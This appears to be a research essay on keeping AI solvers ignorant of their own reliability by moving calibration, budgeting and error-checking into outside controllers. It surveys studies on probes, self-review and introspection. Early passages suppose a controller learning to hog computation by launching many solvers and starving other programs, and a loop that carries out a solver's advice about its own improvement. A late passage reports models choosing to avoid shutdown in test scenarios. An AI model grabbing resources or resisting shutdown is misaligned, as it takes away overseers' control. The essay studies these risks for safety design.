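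In a design with a simple outside record, no single part has information about both the solver and the world. A solver trained on the internet may have a good deal of information about how programmers respond to what they read, but if it is self-ignorant, it can't pick out its own outputs. The reliability table contains information about the solver but none about the world. This separation is an advantage over a single network that does everything.

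Learned controllers can erode this advantage. MetaCtrl's controller is a language model with whatever general knowledge it gained in earlier training, and it was then trained by reinforcement learning on the results of its own actions. Byrnes counted traditional reinforcement learning agents as self-aware because they represent their own actions. MetaCtrl's controller has only four actions, and the only results it trained on were a graded answer and its length, so any self-knowledge it has is very narrow. A controller that could hire workers, request more computation and write instructions would have much more to learn about the effects of its choices. If such a controller is also a capable model, moving the self-model into it may combine the two kinds of knowledge that Byrnes wanted to keep apart.

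### Can the whole act as if it had both?

Even if no single part meets both conditions, the parts together may. Byrnes suggested improving his oracle by describing it to itself in the third person and asking how scientists might make such a system better. He thought this would be quite safe, with people reading the answer and deciding what to do.

Suppose a program replaces those people. It sends the solver the system's own records, with the question of what an AI system with these records should do to solve more problems, and carries out the answer. The solver answers a question about some AI system, and the program, which has no model of the world, applies the answer to the system that produced it. This supplies the missing link between "that system" and "this one", so the solver and the program together can plan their own future with foresight. Byrnes anticipated something similar in a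 footnote, writing that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model, with results that are hard to predict.

Another commenter on the post proposed a test for agency that doesn't mention self-awareness. An agent has actions available, a model of the world in which those actions can vary, and a criterion for choosing among them by their predicted results. Whether a system's memory includes "I am running on this specific computer" doesn't determine whether it is an agent. By this test, the loop above is an agent even if the solver in it is not.

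Some of Byrnes's critics thought that a system could be dangerous without any foresight. One imagined a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. It accidentally finds a security hole, then a way to get zeros over the network, and eventually destroys life on Earth. The commenter admitted that the story needed a lot of luck. Earlier in the thread, Byrnes had argued that processes that just repeat whatever happens to work, as bacteria do, are much easier to control than ones that plan.

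The same critic recalled, without giving a source, a program that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its competitors ran out. If the story is right, it is a more realistic warning about outside control, because the controller allocates computation. Without needing a model of the machine or of itself, a controller rewarded for right answers might learn by trial and error that starting 50 solvers at once raises its score, even if this stops every other program on the machine.

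One critic added financial markets to the earlier objection about evolution. Another reader replied that evolution and markets both contain agents with their own goals, and that the behaviour of each system may come from those agents. A loop made of a self-ignorant solver and a table contains no such agents, so the comparison may not apply to it.

The best argument for outside control is that a person can read what the controller stores. An engineer can confirm in seconds that a two-row table contains nothing about shutdown, but nobody can check the billions of weights in a solver this way. In Brodsky's interview *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, makes a similar argument for SOFAI. She says users can audit decisions, trace which solvers ran and adjust the metacognitive module, and that a change in a company's rules requires new evaluators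 but no retraining of the solvers. This is a developer's account on IBM's own website, and the interview reports no test of how well such audits work.

The advantage shrinks as the controller takes on more kinds of decisions. By Wentworth's result, an optimal regulator that may face many different decisions has to store more about the system, so the most versatile controllers will tend to be the hardest to interpret. MetaCtrl's controller already has four billion parameters to choose among four actions.

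Engineers can also inspect the connections between the parts. In the loop that carries out its own advice, the dangerous link is a line of ordinary code that executes the solver's answer. Engineers can find that line and have a person do that step instead. In a system like Meta's, the link is harder to find because a language model decides at each step what the workers will do and which earlier results they receive. The model's instructions are readable text, but a long run may produce hundreds of them, and each may look harmless on its own.

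## What the solver can no longer do

A solver can't consult the record of its own reliability if that record is kept in a table outside it. People use such information to decide when to stop, when to try another method, which of their steps to doubt, when to ask for help, how to divide their time among problems, and what to practise next. A self-ignorant solver has to leave these decisions to the parts around it or make them without knowing its own strengths and weaknesses.

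A self-ignorant solver can still use facts about the problem, so it can drop an approach when it finds that an integral diverges. It doesn't know facts about itself, such as its tendency to lose a sign in long integrals. The harm from this ignorance depends on how much each job relies on such facts and how well an outside part can supply them.

### What a controller loses by reading only the text

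Suppose one controller reads only the transcript (the question and everything the solver has written so far), while a second also reads the solver's activations. The second controller can follow any rule the first can by ignoring the activations, so its best rule does at least as well on average. It may still do worse in a single run, because a signal that is usually right is sometimes wrong.

David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second. Villuri and colleagues apply this to a model's yes-or-no answers. The network computes the gap between its "yes" and "no" logits from its activations, then computes its answer from that gap, so neither step can add information.

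In the thousand-problem example, 80 of the 400 hard problems are right after 1,000 tokens, and extending a run takes 7,000 more. If right and wrong transcripts look alike, a controller has to extend every run to get all 200 right answers available at 8,000 tokens. With a perfect signal from inside the solver, it would extend only the 320 runs that are wrong.

| What the controller can tell after 1,000 tokens | Runs extended | Extra tokens | Right in the end |
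|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 2.8 million | 200 |
| Exactly which 80 answers are right | 320 | 2.24 million | 200 |
| Recognises 48 of the 80 right answers, but also accepts 32 wrong ones | 320 | 2.24 million | 188 |

The perfect and noisy signals both save 20% of the tokens, but the noisy one stops 32 runs that should have continued, 12 of which would have ended in a right answer. With a right answer valued at 40 units and 1,000 tokens at 1 unit, as before, the perfect signal is worth 560 units and the noisy one 80.

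A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so anyone who has the weights can recover the activations by running the solver over the transcript again. In principle, the transcript leaves nothing out. But a controller has limited computation, and one with 4 billion parameters can't reproduce what a much larger solver computes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt them can't use it. Computation can make information usable, and a solver's activations result from computation that a small controller can't do.

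In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on the activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right modestly better than a simple classifier that used the words. On 412 responses that had stated no answer after 48 tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76 and the classifier 0.64. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text also did better than the simple classifier.

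When a solver can't follow a problem, its activations may contain almost nothing for a probe to find. Villuri and colleagues asked models where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On paths too long for the model to track, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.58, barely above chance, and the logits reached 0.54. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the logits 0.59. When a solver has partly worked out the answer, its activations contain information that someone reading only its text may miss.

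This argument counts against controllers that read only text, such as one working with another company's solver. It doesn't count against outside control in general, because a probe can read the activations and pass its result to the controller without giving it to the solver. The argument also holds only if whoever has the extra information uses it well. A solver that manages itself has access to its own activations but may use them badly.

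### One budget for a whole exam

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested how seven reasoning models divide their effort when nobody does it for them. They gave the models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, drawn from a collection of olympiad-level problems with the hardest left out. Each question had a visible point value, and a single token budget covered the whole exam. The models could answer in any order, skip questions or return to them. Five of the models were open, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were previews of DeepSeek-V4.

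Fan and colleagues counted the tokens each model spent on each question and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. They reused the questions in different orders and with different point values to separate the effects of position, difficulty and value.

| Averages by exam length | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effort with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
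| Correlation of effort with difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Correlation of effort with point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Questions that got substantial work (open models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens before the end. They used more tokens on harder questions, but the difference shrank as the exam grew longer. Fan and colleagues think the models were reacting to difficulty rather than planning for it, since a model that has started a hard question tends to keep going.

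A good exam-taker would favor the questions that offer the most points per token. A question worth 12 points that takes 8,000 tokens yields 1.5 points per 1,000, while one worth 3 points that takes 1,000 tokens yields twice as much. To estimate this ratio, Fan and colleagues had each model attempt every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. In the 10-question exams with random point values, the questions that models worked on overlapped with the best-value ones no more than chance would produce (59%), but 76% of them were among the earliest in the exam. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even when given up to 40,960 tokens for each.

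Telling the models to plan helped them reach more questions. In 20-question exams, the share of questions on which the open models did substantial work rose from 40% to 54%. But the models still followed the printed order, and their effort tracked point values no better than before. One DeepSeek model followed the order even more closely. When the exam put the hardest questions first and gave them the fewest points, the two DeepSeek models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

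The simplest outside controller needs no information about the solver. It divides the budget equally among the questions and has the solver answer each one separately. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they managed the budget themselves. With 20 questions, all seven scored lower when they did so, by 5.0 points on average. Separate prompts also remove the distraction of the other questions, so the 5-point gap doesn't measure allocation alone.

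### Plans made in advance

In the exams, a model's plan and its work are mixed together. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) asked for the plan first. It tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each configuration received about 30 problems and half the tokens it had needed to attempt them all, and had to list the problems it would attempt, their order, and how many tokens it would use on each. *TRIAGE* scored the plan against the model's own earlier runs. A score of 0 matches a random order, and 1 matches a planner that knows exactly which problems the model can solve and how many tokens each solution takes.

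The average score was 0.10 when the token allowances were only advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. The binding rule is harsh, because an allowance one token below the recorded length earns nothing and the whole allowance is still deducted from the budget. Zero is the score of a random order, which never has to guess a length, so scoring worse than random is less damning here than it sounds.

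Under the same rule, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept a model's chosen problems and their order but gave each problem an equal share of the budget. This recovered 57% of the gap between the binding and advisory scores. Models also misjudged problems within their reach. When a pool contained only problems the model had solved before, its binding plan still scored below zero in 66 of 71 cases.

This evidence suggests that letting an outside system divide up a present model's effort does little harm and may even help. Developers say that letting a model set its own reasoning length beats a fixed budget, but a fixed budget is the weakest kind of outside control. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, and their methods would be a good way to check whether those models have improved.

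### Switching method, asking for help, choosing practice

Deciding when to switch methods requires a record of how long each method usually takes. Suppose a method suits half of the hard problems. When it suits a problem, it finishes within 4,000 tokens 80% of the time, and otherwise it never finishes. If a run has used 4,000 tokens without finishing, the chance that the method suits the problem falls from 50% to 17%. A controller can calculate this from a token counter and the record of past runs.

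A simple controller can't choose what to try next, because that takes mathematical ability. One solution is to ask the solver at the start for several possible approaches, which is ordinary work on the problem, and start a separate run for each. The controller then only has to decide which runs to stop. A solver left to itself doesn't reliably decide what to pursue or when to stop either. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta cite earlier findings that reasoning models spend too many tokens on trivial problems and abandon promising approaches on hard ones.

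A solver may need help because the question leaves something out or because the problem is too hard for it. It needs no model of itself to notice that a geometry question never gives the radius. Current models are only moderately good at noticing such gaps. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed unanswerable science questions into the pools, the ten models they tested both with and without extended reasoning left 47% of those questions out of their plans with it and 26% without it.

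A confidence wrapper can decide when a problem is too hard and the solver should ask for help. If a right answer is worth 40 units and an expert who always gets it right charges 10, asking is worthwhile whenever the solver's chance is below 75%. For the thousand problems, that means asking about only the hard ones. The wrapper may miss something when the solver has forgotten a fact. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found for a model's own activations on factual questions grew through the network's layers, as one would expect if the model were retrieving a memory. The wrapper also can't identify which lemma the expert should look at, but the solver can if it lists the steps it hasn't proved.

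Choosing what to practise happens between runs, so it needs no live signal. Engineers already choose training problems from outside the solver, and a log of graded attempts contains most of the information they need. Reinforcement learning that compares several runs on one problem learns nothing when every run fails. If the solver has a 1% chance on a problem, eight runs will all fail 92% of the time, compared with the 17% calculated earlier for a 20% chance. A program can read the solver's success rates from the log and pick problems that it sometimes gets right.

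### Which steps to doubt

A self-ignorant solver can check its work by a fixed routine, such as recomputing every tenth line, but it can't focus its checks on the places where it tends to go wrong. Many current models check themselves as they reason. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched outputs for phrases like "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, and only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

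But models are often poor judges of their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models without such reasoning habits fail to correct errors in their own output, yet correct the same errors when they are presented as someone else's. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" prompted some of the missing corrections. An outside program could add such a word at fixed intervals without giving the solver any information about how well it was doing. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier disagreed.

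Whether an outside reviewer does better for the same money depends on which model reviews which. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared a coding model reviewing its own program with a rival model reviewing it. The figures below, from that paper, are percentage-point changes in the share of programs that passed their tests.

| Program written by | Reviewed by | Change in pass rate | Added cost per task |
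|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | +12.9 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.1 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | $0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | −8.6 | $0.16 |

Review by Claude looks like the best purchase only if Claude working alone is left out of the comparison. Claude alone passed 91.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5's programs passed 89.7% after Claude's review. Claude alone also cost less than its review of GPT-5.5's work. It cost about $0.22 per task, because the $0.16 for self-review added 72% to Claude's cost.

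Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They paired 12 open models in 48 ways and had each model in a pair review and, if necessary, rewrite the other's answers to questions that a program could grade. The reviewed answers beat the stronger model working alone in only 9 of 96 cases, and review used 2.6 to 2.8 times as much computation.

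The reviewers failed largely because they followed what they read. One question asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, which means counting the primes up to 31. A Llama model stopped its list at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, correctly answered 11. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it wrote down the correct limit of 31, copied the list that ended at 29, and answered 10. On questions that the reviewer could solve alone but the other model could not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did.

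Reading its own answer did a model less harm, since it kept over 90% of the right answers it would have given alone. This is some evidence for self-review, though it measures whether a model keeps right answers, not whether it corrects wrong ones.

Zhang and Shrestha got better results by having both models answer separately and a small classifier choose between the answers. This beat the stronger model alone by 1.2 points and used 1.9 times as much computation. The gain is small, but an outside judge evidently does better if it answers in a separate run before it sees the solver's answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues let verifiers accept or reject answers but not rewrite them. They found that a verifier from a different model family helped most and a model verifying its own answers helped least.

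Few studies test tasks where a reviewer has to find flaws in a long document. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are real. Self-review in the original session scored 27.1% and review by the same model in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. A fresh review plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two fresh reviews. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than from using a different model. Song also excluded one self-review run of doubtful origin and couldn't verify the other same-model records.

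### Long tasks without a checker

Errors add up in long work. If each step of a proof has a 2% chance of being wrong, a 40-step proof has a 45% chance of containing no errors. If a judge catches 80% of the wrong steps and the solver repairs them, that chance rises to 85%. With the same judge, a 400-step argument has only a 20% chance of ending up without errors. A formal verifier would catch them all, but much important work is not in a form it can check.

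*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a short program could test. Unless someone writes the proof in a language like Lean, people have to read it to check it. In one benchmark of prose proofs, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Software design is harder still to check, since tests can show that a program works today but not that its structure will make later changes easy.

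The evidence is mixed on whether the judge must be as able as the solver. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models that solve more problems also judge solutions more accurately. Judges also do much worse on harder problems. A specialised verifier scored 78.3 at finding errors on an older test but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses recent, open-ended contest problems. However, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that smaller open models were at most about 10% behind the best ones at judging contest proofs. The smaller models were less consistent, but with better prompts Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

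Research proofs, unlike contest proofs, may rest on mathematics that is not well known. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a general judge caught eight of ten invalid research-level proofs. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style. When a stricter procedure made the judge trace the source of each step's outside knowledge, it caught all ten. Ten proofs is a small sample, but the result suggests that a careful procedure can make up for some missing ability.

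A judge needs some information that isn't in the work itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems and then human experts screened 700 conjectures listed as open. They counted 13 as addressed, but solutions to eight of those had already been published, which rechecking the argument would not reveal.

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes a long project in which the author worked with an AI system whose mistakes looked just like its successes. When a search returned nothing because of a rounding fault, the result looked like proof that no solution existed. The author's main contribution was to ask what independent fact each claim had been tested against, what the output would look like if it were wrong, and how long the next computation would take. The system neglected the last question most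 often. All three questions came from outside the solver, but asking them well took someone who understood the mathematics.

If the judge has to be nearly as capable as the solver, moving the doubting outside the solver could double the computation. Such a judge might also combine the two kinds of knowledge that Byrnes wanted to keep apart.

### Which jobs move out most cheaply

This ranking runs from the job with the smallest drawbacks when moved out of the solver to the one with the largest. The order is a judgement, and I am most confident about the top and bottom.

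| Job | What the outside part needs | What the system gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What to practise next | A log of graded attempts | Almost nothing |
| 2. How to divide effort over many tasks | An equal split, or a record of success rates at different budgets | Little so far, since models do this badly |
| 3. When to stop | The text, ideally with a probe on the activations | Some tokens when it reads only text |
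| 4. When to ask for help | A calibrated score and the price of help | Some awareness of forgotten facts |
| 5. When to switch method | A record of how long each method takes | Insight into which method to try next |
| 6. Which steps to doubt, without a formal checker | A judge nearly as able as the solver | Much of the simplicity of outside control |

Practice comes first because people already make that decision, and it can wait until the runs are over. Dividing effort ranks above stopping because it can use past records, while a stopping rule has to judge unfinished work. Asking for help ranks above switching methods because a single number can settle it, whereas switching requires comparing approaches that the controller has to rely on the solver to suggest.

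Where doubt, the last job, ranks in the table depends on the task. With a formal verifier, an outside part can check a step using much less computation than the solver took to write it, and needs no skill in the subject, so doubt would rank near the top. A solver therefore loses least from self-ignorance where rules can settle what is right, and most in research, design and argument, where people most want a solver that can tell which of its own steps to distrust.

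## Whether solvers come to represent their own reliability unasked

Moving calibration, budgeting and error checking out of the solver keeps it ignorant of itself only if training hasn't already given it a self-model. Training a network on right answers or ordinary text doesn't explicitly require it to track its own success rate, but it may learn to do so if that helps with the task. There is good evidence that solvers carry information about their own reliability, limited evidence that they act on it, and almost none that they connect it to a concept of themselves.

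### What probes find

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could estimate quite accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. Ashuach and colleagues list this among the results that led researchers to look for the same information in the models' activations. A probe can find it there even when nobody has asked the model to judge itself.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers of six open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, were correct. Such models often reach several answers while working on one problem, so the researchers split the reasoning wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each part and compared it with the correct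 one. The probes' input was the solver's last-layer activations at the end of each part. In many cases the best probe was just a weighted sum of these activations, so the information is easy to extract.

The table gives AUROCs for one solver, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each row gives the results for a probe trained on one set of problems and tested on all four.

| Probe trained on | School maths (GSM8K) | Contest maths (MATH) | Harder contest maths (AIME) | Logic puzzles (KnowLogic) |
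|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Contest maths | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on school or contest maths transferred well between the two, but not to logic. On AIME, the transferred probes had calibration errors of 25% to 31%, so their scores would need correcting before a gate could use them, though these figures come from only 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues say all their probes had AUROCs above 0.7 and calibration errors below 0.1 when tested on the kind of problem they were trained on. But their tables include an AUROC of 0.67 and errors as high as 0.14, so the results are good but less uniform than they suggest.

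The probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before it appeared. On contest maths, its accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a part. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because about 77% of this solver's intermediate answers were right, so calling every answer right would have nearly matched the peak. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the probe could separate right answers from wrong ones.

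Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the solver once its confidence in an answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the solver used 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With a threshold of 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%. At a similar number of tokens, the probe scored 87.4%, while a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of answers scored about 82.5%. They tested only one solver on one set of problems, but the results show that this solver often kept working after its activations contained enough information to stop. From this they concluded that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but don't make full use of that information.

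A probe on an ordinary Llama model of the same size, without training on long reasoning, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues think that training on long reasoning may have strengthened the information the probe reads. Nobody had asked this solver to rate itself, but it learned by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which presumably contains many examples of a model doubting and checking its work.

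### Easy problems or good attempts?

A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting anything about the solver's attempt, because it may only be recognising easy problems. In the thousand-problem example, a wrapper that gives every easy problem 90% and every hard one 20% has an AUROC of 0.86, although it ignores everything the solver writes.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this explanation on 192,315 public answers by DeepSeek-R1. The method predicted whether each answer was right using only the model's other answers to the same problem, and 92% of the problems had only one other answer. Without reading the question or the reasoning, it reached an AUROC of 0.873, in the middle of the 0.79 to 0.95 range published for probes that read activations.

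Some of the right-and-wrong pairs behind an AUROC come from the same problem and the rest from different problems, so Bulut splits the score into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which both answers are to the same problem. Suppose a solver gets an easy problem right in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard one right in 2 of 10. The 11 right and 9 wrong answers make 99 pairs, and in 25 of them both answers are to the same problem. A probe that only recognises the easy problem does no better than chance on those 25, but it ranks 72 of the other 74 correctly. Its pooled AUROC is (12.5 + 72) / 99, or 0.85. If a study records one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and readers can't tell from its AUROC whether the probe found anything beyond difficulty.

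Comparing attempts at the same problem separates the two explanations because it holds difficulty constant. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that reads activations after four tokens of reasoning, using 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 128 contest problems.

| Predictor | Compared across | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the first four tokens | All problems together | 0.849 |
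| Success rate of the problem's other attempts, no probe | All problems together | 0.981 |
| Probe on the first four tokens | Attempts at the same problem | 0.496 |

The last row covers the 22 problems on which the model's results varied enough to compare. On these problems, the probe stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. Even a probe trained to ignore differences between problems reached only 0.556 at 32 tokens. Most of that signal came from three problems, and in two of those the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

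Bulut's experiments used small models and covered only the early part of the reasoning, so they don't refute Zhang and colleagues, who read activations at the points where answers appear. Zhang and colleagues' Llama solver gave about seven intermediate answers per contest problem, so they could have compared answers to the same problem, but their published scores pool all the problems. Bulut predicts that comparing within problems would substantially lower those scores.

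*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did find a signal when it compared right and wrong answers to the same logic question. A probe read the first 48 tokens of each answer, before either had stated a conclusion, and scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The signal was strongest when the wrong attempt would commit to its answer first, so the probe may partly have been detecting haste, much as in Bulut's three problems. A language model that read only the same 48 tokens did about as well, and the results for school maths and for another version of the model were inconclusive.

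Any reader can get some information about the attempt from the text, and the solver has no special access to that information. Ashuach and colleagues looked for special access on questions where two models disagreed, and found only the small advantage for facts described earlier. They trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreements only for testing. If they had trained only on the disagreements, a probe on the other model's activations could have scored perfectly by learning to predict that model's result and reversing it.

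Even when a solver recalls facts, its internal states may not show when it is wrong. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues in which a model's internal states looked the same when it recalled a false fact as when it recalled a true one. In that case, neither the solver nor a probe can detect the error.

### Does the solver act on the information?

Training can produce a checking mechanism without any reward for checking. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40 (40 × 14 / 20). Training rewarded correct final answers and reasoning in the required format. The trained model tried one combination after another and marked each as "this works" or "not 28".

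Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produced this verdict. They suspected attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, because the target number is in the prompt. They found 33 of the model's 576 heads that directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target when the model reached a right answer. When they switched off all 33, or just three chosen from them, the model almost always marked the correct combination as wrong and went on trying others. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of heads chosen at random.

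Lee and colleagues also tested the original model, before reinforcement learning, by prompting it with worked examples. Switching off the 33 heads disrupted its checking too, while switching off the three heads had less effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads. In a 14-billion-parameter general reasoning model, they had to switch off 351 heads to disrupt checking, and even then the model usually marked a correct solution as wrong and then corrected itself a few words later.

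This is good evidence that the solver acts on information about its answer, but that information isn't a self-model. "This combination makes 28" is a fact about arithmetic, and the heads check it by comparing the result with a number in the prompt, as an ordinary program would. A self-ignorant solver can use facts like that. Lee and colleagues also point out that most reasoning tasks don't provide the answer to compare with, so checking there must depend on general knowledge, and they don't know where in the network that happens. They didn't measure how much accuracy a general model would lose if its checking were permanently removed, which a designer would most want to know.

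Other experiments suggest that solvers have more information than they use. The small model that answered "yes" to 1,200 logic questions had the right verdict in its activations, and Villuri and colleagues found that four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 50% to about 82%. The examples changed the model's threshold for answering "yes" but left its ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged. The verdict was about a logic problem, not the model's own reliability, but the case shows that a few examples can be enough to make a model use information it already had.

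Information about correctness inside a model doesn't always help it answer better. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) interrupted reasoning models with questions and found that the resulting change in activations carried partial information about correctness. This signal was only weakly related to difficulty, so it didn't just reflect which problems were easy. But the interruptions didn't consistently lead the models to right answers, and interrupting where a model was uncertain could make it abandon correct reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports several failed attempts to improve a model's answers with a probe's signal, including steering the activations, running more computation on questions that seemed hard, and training a small add-on.

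### Does the solver have a concept of itself?

A solver's report about its own state could come from what it has read about AI, from its own earlier words, or from the state itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a series of experiments at Anthropic, sets four criteria for telling these apart. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, which excludes a model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned the phrase in training. The model must not infer the state from text it has already written. It must also represent the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", and not just have a tendency to write "love".

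Lindsey tested whether reports depend on the state by putting known states into the model, a method called concept injection. In one example, the experimenter recorded activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text, which left a pattern that represents something like "all caps". The experimenter then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Control trials had no injection.

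With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In one example, the model reported an injected thought that it related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, which Lindsey takes as evidence that the detection happened inside the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the false alarm rate in the original experiments at about zero.

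Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a concept of self. The experimenter put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. But when the experimenter also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. The model must have used some record of its earlier states to decide whether it had produced the word. This is the kind of link between "that output" and "my output" that Byrnes wanted to keep out of an oracle.

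Lindsey cautions that the abilities fail most of the time, that injection puts a model in a situation that doesn't arise in normal use, and that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. The experiments also don't address reliability. A model that detects an injected thought about capital letters may still have no information about how often it solves hard problems.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations and compared them with other models trained on the same behaviour. According to Ashuach and colleagues, the models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, but mostly in simple settings, and the advantage often didn't carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

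Other researchers have reproduced concept injection in open models and disagree about what it shows. An injection might push a model towards answering "yes" to any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study by Godet that counts against this explanation, because detection stayed above chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer. Lederman and Mahowald also replicated the effect, and asked whether models infer an anomaly because the injection makes the text seem unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models which detect injections can't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to their input, as would be expected if the models were detecting anything unusual rather than recognising the injection itself.

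*Latent Introspection* also found signs of detection in the probabilities that open models assigned to their next words, even when the models wrote that they had noticed nothing. It cites a report that the ability is absent in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and emerges in later training. If that holds up, a solver trained only to predict is less likely to acquire it. But the ability can be easy to bring out. Rivera and Africa, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used light fine-tuning to raise detection to as much as 95.5% on concepts not included in the training, with no false alarms.

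Models can be poor at tracking their own knowledge in ordinary tasks. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models without extended reasoning correctly answered 95.0% of questions about what a teammate knew, but only 61.5% of questions about what they themselves knew. A designer of self-ignorant solvers might welcome that gap, though models that reason at length may not have it.

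### Where the information comes from, and what a designer can close

Text about AI is the most obvious place for a solver to get a concept of self, and a designer can filter it out. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They replaced the flagged text, 9.3% of the main training data, with other text. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown.

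| Model | Misaligned choices, main set of scenarios | Misaligned choices, separate set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did little harm to the model's abilities. After further training as assistants, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven standard tests and the ordinary one averaged 0.49. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

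The experiment measured how a model expects an AI assistant to behave, not whether the model considers itself one. It therefore shows that text about AI shapes behaviour, but not that filtering out such text keeps a model ignorant of itself. Even the filtered model later trained on about two million conversations, which gave it plenty of practice as an assistant.

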